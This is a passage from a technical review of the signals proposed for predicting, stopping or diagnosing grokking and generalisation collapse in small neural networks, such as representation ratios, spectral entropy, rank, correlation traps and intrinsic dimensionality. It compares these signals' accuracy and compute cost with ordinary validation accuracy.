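Here μ_c is the mean representation of class c, and the average in the denominator is over the examples in that class. The ratio rises when the class means move apart or the examples within each class move closer together. It resembles the reciprocal of Han and colleagues' clustering measure, but they computed theirs on training examples.

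Golwala trained one-layer transformers on multiplication modulo 97, using 30% of the pairs and a weight decay of 1.0. The method flags a run when the ratio exceeds 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. Golwala chose this threshold on one separate seed and then kept it fixed. In eight seeds, the flag came 500 to 1,300 steps before test accuracy reached 95%, an average of 950 steps.

This is better evidence of prediction than exists for most signals. The onset of generalisation had a standard deviation of about 500 steps across the networks, but the time between the flag and the onset had a standard deviation of only about 270. Waiting for the flag and adding 950 steps would therefore have given a more accurate forecast than guessing the average onset. However, all eight networks generalised, so the experiment can't show how often the flag goes up in networks that never generalise.

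The stopping test ended each of five runs 200 steps after the flag. The table compares each stopping step with the step at which the same run reached 95% when allowed to continue.

| Seed | Flag | Stop | Accuracy at the stop | 95% accuracy reached | Steps saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 4,200 | 35.2% | 4,800 | 600 |
| 1 | 4,000 | 4,200 | 31.6% | 5,200 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 4,400 | 4,600 | 36.5% | 5,100 | 500 |
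| 42 | 3,900 | 4,100 | 7.1% | 5,900 | 1,800 |
| 123 | 3,500 | 3,700 | 99.3% | 3,700 | 0 |

Golwala reports an average saving of 18.6%, measured from the flag. Measured from when training stopped, the average is 14.4%, and the only run that ended with a useful network saved nothing. The other four saved steps by stopping before the network had learned the task. Golwala acknowledges that the flag doesn't show how long full generalisation will take, but calls the 200-step grace period conservative and the savings probably a lower bound. The accuracies suggest that the grace period was too short.

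A longer grace period would solve the accuracy problem but would no longer save training steps. The longest lead in these five runs was 2,000 steps. If every run had continued for that long after its flag, all five would have reached 95% accuracy, but they would have stopped an average of 1,020 steps later than under a rule that waited for 95%.

The right grace period also changes with the task and the amount of data. In single runs, the flag came 2,900 steps before the onset on division and 14,800 steps before it on combining permutations (step 5,400 versus step 20,200). With 40% of the multiplication pairs for training, the flag came 500 steps after the onset, and with 50% they came at the same time. Golwala suggests that harder tasks have longer leads, which is plausible, but one run per task is weak evidence when onsets vary so much between seeds.

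The ratio has a more basic disadvantage as a stopping signal. Computing it requires the correct answers to the held-out questions, and anyone who has those can measure validation accuracy directly. At each stop, accuracy was at least 7%, compared with about 1% for guessing, so someone watching accuracy would have seen that generalisation had begun but was far from complete in four of the runs.

### What each measurement costs

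Golwala timed the signals on the same machine, where one training step took 3.31 milliseconds. The last column shows how much longer training takes with a check every 100 steps.

| Measurement | Time per check | Added training time |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the weights | 0.34 ms | 0.1% |
| Spectral entropy of two weight matrices | 3.66 ms | 1.1% |
| Class-distance ratio | 136 ms | 41% |

With checks every 100 steps, computing the class-distance ratio takes more time than the stopping rule saved. Checking every 500 steps reduces the added time to about 8%, but the flag can then appear up to 400 steps later. In a second timing, the ratio took 82 milliseconds for 1,000 examples, which would still add about 25% with checks every 100 steps. The ratio requires little arithmetic, so better code could probably make it much faster.

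Truong and colleagues' entropy check uses little compute in a small network, taking about 8 milliseconds on different hardware. Validation accuracy also uses little compute, since it is calculated from the network's answers without a covariance matrix or eigenvalues. The entropy has a clear practical advantage only when correct answers are scarce or expensive.

### Abandoning runs that show no drop

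Truong and colleagues also propose using entropy to decide when to abandon a run. They write that if the entropy levels off without falling, the network is unlikely to generalise however long it trains. All ten of their main runs generalised, so those runs can't test this claim. The closest evidence is two runs from their mixing experiment with rescaled weights, which neither crossed the threshold nor generalised within 50,000 steps. Even if neither run would ever have generalised, two failures are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with up to 78% of such runs succeeding (1 − 0.05^(1/2) ≈ 0.78).

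Other measures of rank would give worse results. In all 45 of Mehendale and Chopra's plain networks, the rank of the first layer began to fall only after test accuracy had reached 95%. A rule that abandoned runs whose rank had not fallen would have ended all 45 if it acted before then.

A hypothetical sweep of 100 runs shows how the errors add up. Each run has a budget of 50,000 steps. If no run is stopped early, 16 generalise at step 12,000, four generalise at step 27,000, and the other 80 never generalise.

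The rule ends any run whose rank hasn't dropped by step 10,000. Suppose that by then rank has dropped in the 16 faster successful runs and in 40 of the 80 failing runs, but not in the four slow successful runs. The rule then ends 44 runs, including four that would have generalised. Whichever rule is used, a run that generalises stops as soon as it does.

| Rule | Successful networks | Total steps | Steps per success |
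|---|---|---|---|
| Full budget for every other run | 20 | 4,300,000 | 215,000 |
| End runs with no drop by step 10,000 | 16 | 2,632,000 | 164,500 |
| End every run by step 30,000 | 20 | 2,700,000 | 135,000 |
| End every run by step 20,000 | 16 | 1,872,000 | 117,000 |
| No drop by step 10,000, and a limit of 20,000 | 16 | 1,432,000 | 89,500 |

The rank rule saves 1,668,000 steps, or 39%, but loses a fifth of the good runs. A limit of 30,000 steps saves nearly as much, loses no good runs and requires no measurement. The rank rule becomes useful when combined with a limit of 20,000 steps, because both lose the same four slow runs and the rank rule stops half of the failing runs earlier.

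The fixed limits look good partly because I chose them to fit the onsets, but a threshold for the drop also has to be set from earlier runs. A more accurate signal would change the result. If all 20 good runs had dropped by step 10,000 and only 10% of the bad runs had, the rank rule alone would keep every success and use 1,420,000 steps, or 71,000 per success.

The assumed rates of 80% and 50% match those of the alarm in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*. On another set of seeds, that alarm missed every successful run, so stopping runs in which it did not go off would have ended all the successful ones. The study presents the alarm as a way to find periods worth inspecting, and explicitly not as a rule for intervening.

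### Accuracy that falls long after the jump

The third reason to stop is that a network can lose its ability to generalise. Prakash and Martin (2025), in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, trained a plain three-layer network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits for ten million steps, with starting weights eight times the usual size and no weight decay. Test accuracy rose after about step 100,000 and peaked at about step one million. It then fell to about 50% while training accuracy remained perfect, a fall they call "anti-grokking".

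*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (Prakash and Martin, 2026) reports a similar fall, from 97% to 68% on average, in a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. Both networks lost much of their ability to generalise but still did better than guessing, which would give 10% on the digits and less than 1% on the addition task. The abstract nevertheless describes accuracy as collapsing to chance.

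Their main signal comes from shuffling. They take a weight matrix, put its entries in random order, and look at its spectrum again. Shuffling destroys any pattern in the arrangement of the weights, so the spectrum should look random. For a matrix with N rows and M columns, with N at least as large as M, the eigenvalues of WᵀW/N should then stay below about

λ₊ = σ² (1 + √(M/N))²

where σ² is the variance of the entries. An eigenvalue far above this limit, which they call a correlation trap, must come from the values of the weights and not from their arrangement. A few enormous weights can produce one. In a 200 × 200 matrix the limit is 4σ², and a single weight more than about 28 times σ is enough to exceed it.

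In the digit network, the first two layers had no traps at step 100,000 or at the peak. By the end, the first layer had an average of 7.5 and the second had one. The transformer's matrices went from none to an average of about five. Finding traps requires only the weights, which would be useful to someone who has no labelled examples.

It is less clear that traps appear early enough to act on. Prakash and Martin say that traps appear at the onset of the fall, and show one example from just before it, but don't report how many steps earlier it appeared. In a comparison run with a weight decay of 0.01, traps also appeared in both layers, although accuracy fell only slightly and then stayed near its peak. Stopping at the first trap would therefore have prevented little harm in that run, though it would also have sacrificed little accuracy because the network had already generalised.

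A second signal, α, measures how quickly large eigenvalues become rarer as their size λ increases, and is found by fitting their density to λ^(−α). Prakash and Martin expect the best networks to have an α of about 2 and treat lower values as a sign of overfitting. In the digit network, the average α was 2.9 at peak accuracy and 1.1 after accuracy fell. In their 2025 paper, α falls below 2 before and during the loss of accuracy, but in the 2026 paper it does so just after accuracy has dropped. In the transformer, α rose from about 2.0 to 3.9. A rule to stop training when α falls below 2 might therefore act too late in the digit network and would probably never take effect in the transformer.

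The size of the weights, the share of inactive units, a measure of circuit complexity and absolute weight entropy did not clearly mark the fall in generalisation. Absolute weight entropy, −Σ|w| log|w|, describes the sizes of individual weights rather than the number of directions in use. Earlier work had linked a sharp drop in this entropy to generalisation, but Prakash and Martin found that it also dropped sharply as generalisation collapsed, so the drop alone could not show which was happening.

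Neither paper tracks the spectral entropy of the activations. Truong and colleagues suggest that a late rise in this entropy might mark this kind of collapse, but their runs ended far too early to test the idea. Anyone with labelled validation data can use ordinary early stopping at this stage, provided the patience counter starts only after the jump.

### Wrong labels and rising dimensionality

Researchers had used dimensionality to control training before anyone described grokking, but they watched for a rise in it. In *Dimensionality-Driven Learning with Noisy Labels*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2018) trained image networks on data with up to 60% of the labels wrong. At first the dimensionality of the representations fell and test accuracy improved. Later, as the networks memorised the wrong labels, dimensionality rose and accuracy fell. With correct labels, dimensionality fell and then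 levelled off.

They measured local intrinsic dimensionality. It works like the intrinsic dimension that Brown and colleagues measured, but uses the distances r₁ to r_k to an example's k nearest neighbours in a batch, instead of only two:

LID = −[(1/k) Σᵢ log(rᵢ / r_max)]⁻¹

Here r_max is the largest of these distances. Ma and colleagues used 20 neighbours and averaged over ten batches of 128 examples, which took 1 to 2% of the training time.

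Their rule uses dimensionality to determine when to change how the network is trained, rather than when to stop training. It compares each epoch's dimensionality with the values from the preceding few epochs. If the new value is more than two standard deviations above their mean, training returns to the previous epoch's network. It then continues with each example's target replaced by a mixture of the given label and the network's own prediction. The prediction gets more weight as dimensionality rises.

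With 40% of labels wrong on CIFAR-10, the method reached 83.4% test accuracy, compared with 73.5% for ordinary training and 82.8% for the best competing method. On handwritten digits with 60% wrong labels, it reached 94.7%, compared with 45.5% and 82.9%. It did no noticeable harm when all the labels were correct. These results support the method as a whole, but they don't show how accurate the turning point is by itself, because the changed targets may account for much of the improvement.

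Wrong labels seem to be a good case for a signal that needs no labels, but noisy validation data can still work. Suppose 40% of the validation labels are wrong, chosen at random from the nine other classes, and the network's mistakes are unrelated to them. A network with true accuracy a then has a measured accuracy of

0.6a + 0.4(1 − a)/9

A fall in true accuracy from 80% to 70% lowers the measured accuracy from about 49% to 43%, so both peak at the same time. This no longer holds if the label errors are systematic, such as when annotators often confuse cats with dogs and the network learns to do the same. Dimensionality might be more useful there, but Ma and colleagues left that kind of noise for future work.

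*A Simple yet Effective Baseline for Robust Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2019) describes the same fall and rise but attributes it to poorly regularised networks, so it might not appear in a different training setup. *CoLafier* (2024) uses local intrinsic dimensionality to help clean up wrong labels.

### Uses that tolerate errors

A signal that is too unreliable for stopping a run can still help decide when to evaluate the model. If a full evaluation takes as long as 2,000 training steps, evaluating every 1,000 steps of a 50,000-step run would take twice as long as the training. Evaluating every 10,000 steps, plus once when the rank drops, would add only the time of about 12,000 steps. A false alarm would then lead to one extra evaluation, and a jump without a drop in rank would show up at the next scheduled evaluation.

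Golwala's flag would also be a sensible moment to start saving checkpoints more often, since the jump usually comes in the period that follows. In a sweep, someone short of compute could pause the runs that show no drop instead of deleting them, and save the optimiser state along with the weights. If too few of the other runs succeed, the paused ones can resume where they stopped.

Rank can also help diagnose a run that behaves unlike earlier runs with the same architecture, task and settings. If earlier representations used twenty directions and the new one has shrunk to one or two, the run is worth investigating. The cause could be a fault in training, an unusual solution or memorisation, and rank alone is not enough to determine which.

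Researchers can use these signals to study what happens during the plateau. Golwala briefly raised the learning rate or weight decay when the flag was triggered, and the networks generalised at about step 5,000 on average, compared with step 5,567 without the change. But Golwala didn't make the same changes at other times, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the timing mattered.

Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, took networks that had memorised their data, temporarily changed the weight decay, and recorded how much earlier or later the networks generalised. They repeated this from hundreds of starting points along the plateau before generalisation. In one run on a parity task, test accuracy reached 95% at about epoch 9,600. Changes made before about epoch 5,000 had no consistent effect. After that, stronger weight decay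 reliably made the network generalise earlier and weaker weight decay made it generalise later, even though test accuracy was still at chance.

The network had therefore undergone an important change thousands of epochs before it was visible in its accuracy. The overall size of the weights hardly moved during this period, so tracking it would not have revealed the change. Lin and Wang needed 3,310 additional training branches to map this one run, too many for their method to serve as a stopping rule. Effective rank needs much less computation, and measuring it in the same runs would show whether it changes at about the same time and could therefore be used to detect this stage.

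Most people who train networks will have little need for these signals, because grokking is rare outside small algorithmic datasets. Jeffares and van der Schaar report that attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings have failed so far, and that the delay before generalisation usually shrinks as the dataset grows. On other kinds of data, researchers have typically produced grokking by making the starting weights much larger.
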